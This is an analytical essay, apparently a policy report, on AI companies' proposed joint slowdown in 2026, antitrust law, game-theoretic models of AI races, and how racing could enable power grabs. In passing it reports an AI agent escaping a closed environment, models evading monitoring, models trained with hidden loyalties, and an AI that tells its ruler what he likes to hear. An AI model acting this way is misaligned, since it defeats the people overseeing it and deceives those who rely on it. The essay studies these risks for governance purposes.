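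On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the exchange and the reaction to it. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks, or at least give them a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Altman replied that they could start work without a waiver.

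President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the companies would want rules that could bankrupt them. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for Northern California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the essay and replies of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, and that all of them are free to ask Congress for regulation or an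 exemption.

The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement, which may be difficult. Four executives said in public that they liked an idea, but they set no limit or date that any of them could break. But competitors can also make an agreement in public, if one announces what it would do and the others announce that they would do the same.

The companies became more specific in late November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure of his company's progress on the 22nd and proposed that developers use it to set common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on the 30th, took up the idea. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing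 each one. Hours earlier, Amodei had published a second essay, with proposals for legislation. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate.

### What to measure

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The model has done as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time, so its perplexity is 4. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

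Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls this loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for doing tasks such as coding well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

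Companies could also cheat with almost no drawback by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its ability stays the same. Even honest companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, just as members of a cartel that fixes only the price may compete by offering free delivery. Kaplan thinks this would be dangerous because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

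Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two companies seem fairly close on what to measure.

### What the companies did meanwhile

OpenAI stopped some of its work at least twice. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause training. It paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent escaped from another closed environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company's leaders say this came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to resume. It has pledged to pause development if a model reaches a level of risk that it calls critical,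 and several outside experts told Fortune that the July breach may have met that definition. At the end of July, Nolan reported that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. Rivals cannot put much trust in this pledge, because only OpenAI can interpret it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which fits its argument in June that a lone pause would achieve little. Yet on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, though he still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than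 100 employees would move to safety work.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Felstead cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, after six weeks a rival that carried on would have AI that could complete tasks about 27 per cent longer. That is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic also had unreleased models in reserve. Kaplan's figures include three, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The company could therefore delay training and probably still have a better product to sell.

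AI companies kept releasing new models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a week before Altman endorsed a slowdown, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown has reason to keep going until it gets a deal that its rivals cannot easily break. A company that never wanted a slowdown would act much the same up to that point, so the releases don't show whether OpenAI was sincere.

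### Detecting and punishing a breach

No company can yet tell whether another is keeping to a limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, points out that OpenAI calculates its published scores from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. He adds that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Unreleased models are even harder to check. Anthropic's rivals learned about its three unreleased models because Kaplan chose to publish the figures.

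Inspectors would also miss a lot if they looked only at the largest training runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took less than 10²⁶ calculations each to train, and often far less. He said people tend to overestimate how much computing power these models needed.

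Amodei's plan deals with inspection most directly. He wants a law that requires testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and independent evaluators inside each company with "employee-like access". These evaluators could notice a secret model much sooner than a rival could, so a cheating company would have less time to pull ahead.

Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that companies kept to the limits, what would happen to a company that broke them, or where the first limit should be set. Without a penalty, the other companies could respond to a violation only by abandoning the limits too. That would hurt every company in the agreement, and it might hurt the violator least, because it would already be ahead.

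The government could punish companies much more precisely. According to Nolan, the Trump administration had restricted new models for two months before the July statement. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government with that power could enforce a slowdown if it wanted one. But officials had acted with few rules and little transparency, and a president who can decide case by case which companies may sell their models can also reward the ones that obey him. Amodei's plan would reduce this danger if Congress wrote into law the thresholds at which the government must act. Faisal notes that Altman and Brockman did not mention a role for government.

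Even if the four companies in the lawsuit complied perfectly, the slowdown would not cover Meta or any Chinese developer. In September Doctorow estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only four months behind the leading American models. A six-month pause could therefore give the Chinese models the lead. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted an international effort partly for this reason. Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers from a rival's model. The crackdown would slow down developers who are behind, but it would also protect Anthropic's business.

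### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

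A safety argument might not protect the companies even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous. Felstead thinks that frontier AI might persuade a court to be more lenient, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers would have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation, and that losing could mean paying three times the plaintiffs' losses in damages.

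The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the others pause work on similar models until somebody finds a way to make them safe. Letting each company decide for itself whether to pause carries little legal risk, but nothing would stop a company from carrying on. A formal agreement to pause carries the most legal risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend legally than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

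Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more reliable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as common limits that each developer would adopt individually. This is probably safer in court, but a company could drop its limit without breaking a promise.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts what the law should do (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that antitrust officials have the authority or expertise to trade off competition against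 safety. A third thought the developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation instead. At least one was open to an exemption, so that explicit coordination would not gradually erode competition.

Felstead would prefer a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Until it does, a review letter seems better than a general exemption, because officials could approve joint tests and pauses without letting the companies agree on prices. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, however, so some legal risk would remain.

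### Does safety serve the incumbents?

In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* did so, calling Amodei's doomsday fears convenient because they crush his competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they think properly structured safety talks could go ahead.

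According to Doctorow, the companies might want a truce because customers can easily switch chatbots. A company that spends billions on a better model may lose its customers as soon as a rival releases an even better one. He says many of OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude after a major update. The companies could escape this race by agreeing not to compete, but such a pact would be illegal and would leave the market open to Chinese models. Government permission to slow down, with protection from Chinese competition, would solve both problems.

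OpenAI presents shared limits as a way to keep cautious companies from falling behind while they continue to compete. Altman and Brockman wrote in the proposal of 30 November that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* also rejects a future in which a few companies, governments or individuals hold the power. OpenAI's *our principles* had already allowed for periods of work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The programmer Simon Willison records on his blog that Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models.

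Many people inside the companies clearly believe in the danger. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Neither had anything obvious to gain by saying so. But a company can fear its technology and still prefer rules that suit it. Bores says OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI was resisting the kind of inspection that would have let its rivals and the public trust that it was slowing down.

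### When a slowdown could become a joint takeover

A pact could slow the race and also make a joint takeover easier. To keep one another in check, the companies would need regular private meetings, detailed knowledge of each other's models and a way to stop outsiders from overtaking them. They would need much the same things to take power together. The pact's terms would therefore be better evidence of its purpose than the executives' statements.

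| Term | A pact that slows the race | A pact that could prepare a joint takeover |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training and internal use, as well as sales | Sales only |
| Who inspects | Independent evaluators who also report to courts and legislators | The members themselves |
| Who may join | Any developer that accepts the same rules | Developers the members approve |
| What members discuss | Safety tests and limits | Also prices, customers and political demands |
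| When it ends | On a fixed date or after a public test | When the members decide |

What the companies agree to limit may matter most. Suppose four companies agree not to sell any new model for a year, but continue to train models and use them internally. If ability doubles every four months, by the end of the year they will have AI eight times as capable as anything a court, a newspaper or a smaller company can buy. Cotra proposes the opposite rule, that companies should have to sell any model they use themselves. A limit on training would keep the gap much smaller, and Kaplan's suggestion of tracking how much AI speeds up AI research would help show whether the companies were still racing in private.

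Some secrecy would be legitimate, since inspectors will see trade secrets and may learn how to build dangerous systems. But the companies could publish the limits, the test results and the reasons for excluding anyone without revealing how their models work. Each company should also be free to leave the pact and to report the others to the authorities, because if several of them planned to seize power, one that changed its mind might be the only witness.

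## How fear of rivals speeds up AI development

Three of the four companies whose heads endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 exist partly because their founders feared what someone else would do with advanced AI. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI worried about OpenAI. Each new company was meant to make the future safer, but it also gave existing developers another reason to hurry.

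### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

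A month later he proposed five people to govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay, Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and himself. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that was unclear. Musk agreed. Their first plan to prevent one company from controlling AI would have given control to a small committee.

The public can read these messages because Musk later sued and OpenAI published some of the founders' emails in its defence. They show that competition affected the project from its first day. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman to offer recruits even more. He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained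 of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails contain no evidence that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had any such plan.

In March 2016 Brockman made an optimistic case for OpenAI's work, writing that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But the founders had already agreed privately that they would not always share their work. In January the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, in case someone unscrupulous copied it, and Musk had replied "Yup".

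### The fear of Musk

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more money than a charity could raise, and they discussed creating a company. Musk wanted to run it. In September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew to sixteen members.

A week later, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that this structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most valuable work better than people). They said OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk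 replied within minutes that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018.

At the 2026 trial, Altman described what amounts to a commitment problem. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he told the jury Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. According to Fortune (2026), Altman also said that when Musk's co-founders asked who would take over if he died, Musk replied that perhaps his children would. Altman was defending himself against a competitor, so he had a strong incentive to make Musk look dangerous. But Sutskever and Brockman had raised the same worry in writing nearly nine years earlier.

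After Musk left, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took billions of dollars from Microsoft. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said the restructuring was necessary to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind. The founders had entered the race to stop any one company from controlling AI and had chosen OpenAI's original structure for that purpose, but OpenAI later gave the cost of the race as its reason for changing that structure.

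On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. The jurors found that he had missed a three-year deadline and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

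### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 to pursue their own approach to safety. By the summer of 2022 they had a working version of Claude but held it back, partly because they feared that releasing it would set off a race. OpenAI could not see that Anthropic was holding back. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders heard rumours of an Anthropic chatbot and hurried to release their own, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Google's managers then declared a "code red", and Google released its chatbot Bard a few months later.

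Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking every developer to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. He has said he helped start OpenAI because Google co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. He presented his new project as a third option beside Google and OpenAI.

Fear was surely not these founders' only motive. They also wanted to lead an important technology, and people who want that can easily conclude that nobody else is fit to do it. Meta and the Chinese developers joined the race without giving fear of a rival as their reason, so AI might have advanced nearly as fast without OpenAI. The founders did partly succeed. In 2015 they feared that Google would build advanced AI alone, and Cotra estimates that it now has two close rivals. That makes a takeover by the head of Google less likely, but it leaves three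 companies under pressure to move quickly.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI was founded. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

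Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how a team would feel if it expected the rival to become a dictator.

When no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, each chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

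or full safety if this comes to more than 1. For example, suppose there are two teams and both *μ* and *e* are 1. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and a win is worth *s* to it. The cut also adds one point of risk in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With four teams, each would have won only a quarter of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, and *s* falls to 0.25.

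| Chance of disaster when *μ* is 1 | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% |
| **Four teams, *e* = 1** | 75% | 80% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 42% |
| **Four teams, *e* = 0.5** | 50% | 61% |

Enmity between teams greatly increases the risk they accept. Two teams that only mildly dislike losing take full precautions if they know nothing about each other's ability, while two that dread losing accept a 50% chance of disaster.

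Every case in the table is more dangerous when rivals know each other's abilities. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When *e* is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Two random abilities between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average chance of disaster is the 67 per cent shown in the table.

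The same formula can show why someone would start a second team. Suppose one team works alone and takes every precaution, but a founder dreads its success and values that outcome at 0. If she starts a rival team, she wins half the time and half of her wins are safe, so she has a 25 per cent chance of the result she wants. For someone who would have been content with either winner, the chance of a safe outcome falls from 100 to 50 per cent. A third founder with the same fears would also have reason to start a team, since his chance of the result he wants would rise from 0 to 11 per cent, but the chance of a safe outcome would fall again, to 33 per cent.

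This assumes that a lone team would be careful and that founders are right to fear a rival's success. The model also counts only accidents as failures, so a team that wins safely and then seizes power counts as a success. The table therefore can't show whether one careful team would be better than four careless ones.

### What the newer models add

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a danger that threatens every competitor need not slow a race down. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the first advanced AI destroys both competitors, whoever builds it. A company that holds back while its rival goes ahead faces the same 20 per cent risk and also loses the benefits of building it first. The shared risk therefore doesn't affect the company's decision, which is driven only by the fear of coming second.

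That reasoning fails if a company's restraint would lead its rival to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but possibly later than would be best for them. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still, but by only 1 per cent if both advanced. The firms may carry on until the risk of disaster reaches 3 per cent a month, though both would be better off if they stopped together at 1 per cent.

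If trust is so low that each firm thinks the other is quite likely to race whatever happens, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. With a moderate level of trust, the firms might stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects. Faster detection can even make matters worse at first, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. An early stop becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

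In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause while safety research catches up, then start again. Suppose that both firms' profits grow at 40 per cent a year when they race, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI does in a race. If the firms slow down to keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at only 20 per cent a year. They do better by pacing together than by racing together only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least about 20 per cent a year. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, pacing is the only equilibrium, even without a government to enforce it.

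The firms in this example care only about profit, and a disaster costs them only their future earnings. Executives who also cared about other people's deaths would slow down sooner. But the example shows that rational companies could knowingly take risks that almost nobody outside them would accept.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing about rivals' abilities is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to one another, so a team can use this knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to reward each other's restraint. OpenAI could not do this in 2022 because it did not know that Anthropic was holding Claude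 back.

The early result about the number of teams has held up better. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more developers share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed.

### Racing in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They matched 338 participants in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90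 per cent depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe just as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that cautious people would choose Safe more often.

In one of the fullest statistical models, seeing an opponent choose Unsafe raised a player's odds of choosing it in the next round by about 80 per cent. Falling behind also seemed to make people less careful, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The setbacks in the experiment also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas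 an AI disaster could affect everyone.

### How a race helps someone seize power

Most of this work concerns accidents, but haste can make a deliberate takeover easier too.

One way fear of rivals speeds up AI development is by shortening safety checks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a rival's announcement can push a company to release its own model early and cut its safety tests short. Tests for hidden loyalties would be easy to cut, because a model with a secret loyalty may work well for every customer. If a proper search takes six weeks and the company's lead is eight weeks, a chief executive can refuse the search without seeming to have anything to hide.

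Competition can also weaken the people who are supposed to restrain a leader. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board took him back, and most of its members lost their seats. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not use it without losing most of the company's employees to another developer. But employees can also leave to get away from leaders whose approach they do not share, as Amodei and his colleagues did.

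A third effect is secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will make developers more secretive, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state racing for superintelligence would have to develop it fast and in secret, and that whoever controlled the result would gain unprecedented power at home. Rules that keep foreign spies out of a project also keep out journalists and most legislators. Someone plotting to seize power would then need to deceive or win over only the few people who know what the system can do.

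Finally, a race creates pressure to merge. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and in the table a move from four teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 75 to 50 per cent when enmity is high and nobody knows any team's ability. OpenAI promised in 2019 that it would consider merging with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race. But a merger removes an independent company that could have exposed or resisted a plot. It also makes a joint takeover easier to organise, and a personal takeover too if one person runs the merged company. The number of developers that minimises the risk of accidents may therefore be lower than the number that minimises the risk of power grabs.

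### What competition does for everyone else

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. It released Bard only after ChatGPT had shown that customers might go elsewhere. People who worry about safety can see this as caution giving way to haste, but competition also pushed Google to stop keeping its best system largely to itself. If that system had been good enough to help someone take over a country, the public would have been much safer with several companies selling it.

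Rivals also have a reason to cut prices and find one another's faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Musk's lawsuit, a more hostile form of scrutiny, exposed emails about control of OpenAI that the company would probably have kept private. Scrutiny of unreleased models matters most for preventing a power grab, but it is also the weakest, because rivals can't test them.

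A sole developer would not necessarily be careful either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lone firm still accepts some risk of disaster for profit, though never more than two competing firms do. Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams are sometimes safer. This can happen when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. When *μ* is 8 and *e* is 1, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with four.

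If developers keep their best models for internal use, the public has the dangers of a race without most of these benefits.

### Is secure power safer than contested power?

In 2026 some writers on AI safety went further and argued that one secure ruler, or a small and friendly group, might be less dangerous than a lasting contest between people with powerful AI. They blame rulers' usual bad behaviour on insecurity, greed and poor information. In their view, rulers kill rivals out of fear, exploit subjects for their labour, and cause famines because officials lie to them. They argue that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rival to fear and no need of anyone's labour, could get an honest answer to any question, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost.

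But if many people had such AI, any of them could use it to invent new weapons, and the most ruthless would have an advantage. Preventing this might take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold supreme power anyway. One of these writers puts the chance that having a single ruler would turn out well at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of something very bad at 1 to 10 per cent. The same writer calls these estimates highly uncertain and says that not building such AI yet would be safer still.

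The point about weapons is serious, because a contest that lasts decades leaves more time for a disastrous failed bid for power. But the argument about character has several weaknesses.

Somebody has to win the contest before anyone can hold power securely. If competition for power favours ruthless people and makes them worse, as these writers believe, the winner will probably be worse than average when he takes power. Secure power might improve him over a century, but he could do terrible harm in the first ten years.

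Need also probably doesn't explain most cruelty. Leopold II of Belgium was already a rich king when he took the Congo as his personal property, and his agents killed and mutilated people there to get more rubber. He gave it up in 1908 because campaigners and foreign governments pressured him. Nobody could pressure a ruler with a loyal superintelligence that way. The ruler could ask it whether he was wrong, but he wouldn't have to, and he could train it to tell him what he liked to hear.

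A small chance of a very bad outcome also matters more if the outcome is permanent. Rival powers make terrible mistakes too, but the survivors can often correct them. Under one secure ruler, everyone else would depend forever on the judgement of a person they could not remove.

Lastly, the argument compares one ruler with a world in which very many people can build superweapons. It leaves out other possibilities, such as five competing developers under enforceable laws. The writer who gives those percentages doubts that such a balance could last, since one developer might sabotage the others before they caught up. That is a reason to ask how stable the balance is, but not a reason to help one developer overpower the rest.

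The argument that most rulers would turn out kind could still reduce risk-taking. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, people take fewer risks if they think a rival's victory would be tolerable, so a developer who really believed the argument could accept someone else winning. But if he uses it to justify seeking sole control, rivals who doubt his kindness become more afraid of losing, and so more willing to cut corners to beat him.

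## Rivalry between states

If one person used AI to take control of a country, other countries would still have armies and AI of their own. They would have good reason to stop him before he grew strong enough to rule them too. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others arm themselves and join forces against it, so no state stays dominant for long.

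### How often states combine against the strongest

The theory grew out of European history since about 1500, and for a long time scholars tested it mainly on Europe. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz nevertheless wrote in 1993 that domination by one state had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Nine scholars tested this claim. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports on eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, and *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents them at length. The cases include Assyria, the Greek cities that faced Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

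Under the book's definition, a state balances only if it acts to check the power that might come to dominate the whole system, either by forming an alliance or by strengthening itself. A king who joins the strongest power to beat a neighbour he fears is not balancing, because he makes domination more likely. A system counts as dominated if one state has political and military control over most of it. Rome therefore dominated its system even though it had independent neighbours such as the Parthian Empire.

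Many of the cases ended with one dominant power. A short blog review, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), summarises the book as finding that balancing played a role only about half of the time. That figure is rough because it depends on where one draws each system's borders and when one starts counting. The book's scholars also picked several systems that are famous for their empires. The cases can still refute a universal law, since one clear exception is enough, but we can't use them to estimate the odds that balancing will work next time. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post by the political scientist Daniel Nexon, concludes that this evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory, though a weak version might hold.

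Balancing often failed because each state hoped that another would do the fighting, and a state far from the danger had the most reason to wait. Rulers also had to guess which of several ambitious neighbours was the real threat. Copying the strongest state's army or tax system could take years, because powerful people at home stood to lose from the reforms.

Wohlforth and colleagues find that domination is most likely when the conqueror can govern what it takes, so that each conquest adds to its strength, and when no new powers enter from outside the system. Europe repeatedly gained new powers on its edges, above all Russia and the United States. Today every state belongs to the same system, so no new power can enter from outside. AI might also make conquered land easier to govern, because a conqueror could install AI officials and police instead of finding people willing to serve.

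### How Qin conquered its rivals

*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares Europe with the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC, which exchanged envoys and formed alliances much as European states later did. For over three centuries, the Chinese states behaved roughly as balance-of-power theory predicts. Qi led an alliance that checked Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked Chu again in 632. Qi later stopped Wei from subjugating its neighbours, and in 284 an alliance crushed Qi.

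Qin was a weak state in the far west that had lost land to Wei. From 356 BC its rulers removed the nobility from government and set up a chain of officials that reached down to individual households. They gave land to every registered man, then taxed and conscripted the population heavily. By one estimate, taxes took nearly two-thirds of what a household produced. In the three centuries before these reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those.

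Diplomats in the other states had been urging an alliance against Qin since the 330s BC. Yet Qin fought 51 wars and faced only eight joint responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage.

Hui gives several reasons. The six other states fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often attacked while they were busy. For decades Qi also looked at least as dangerous as Qin, which encouraged the others to destroy Qi. After Qi's defeat, Qin was clearly the main threat, but Zhao, the only state still strong enough to resist, agreed to stay out while Qin seized the western half of Chu in 279 BC. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and its six rivals together could no longer match it.

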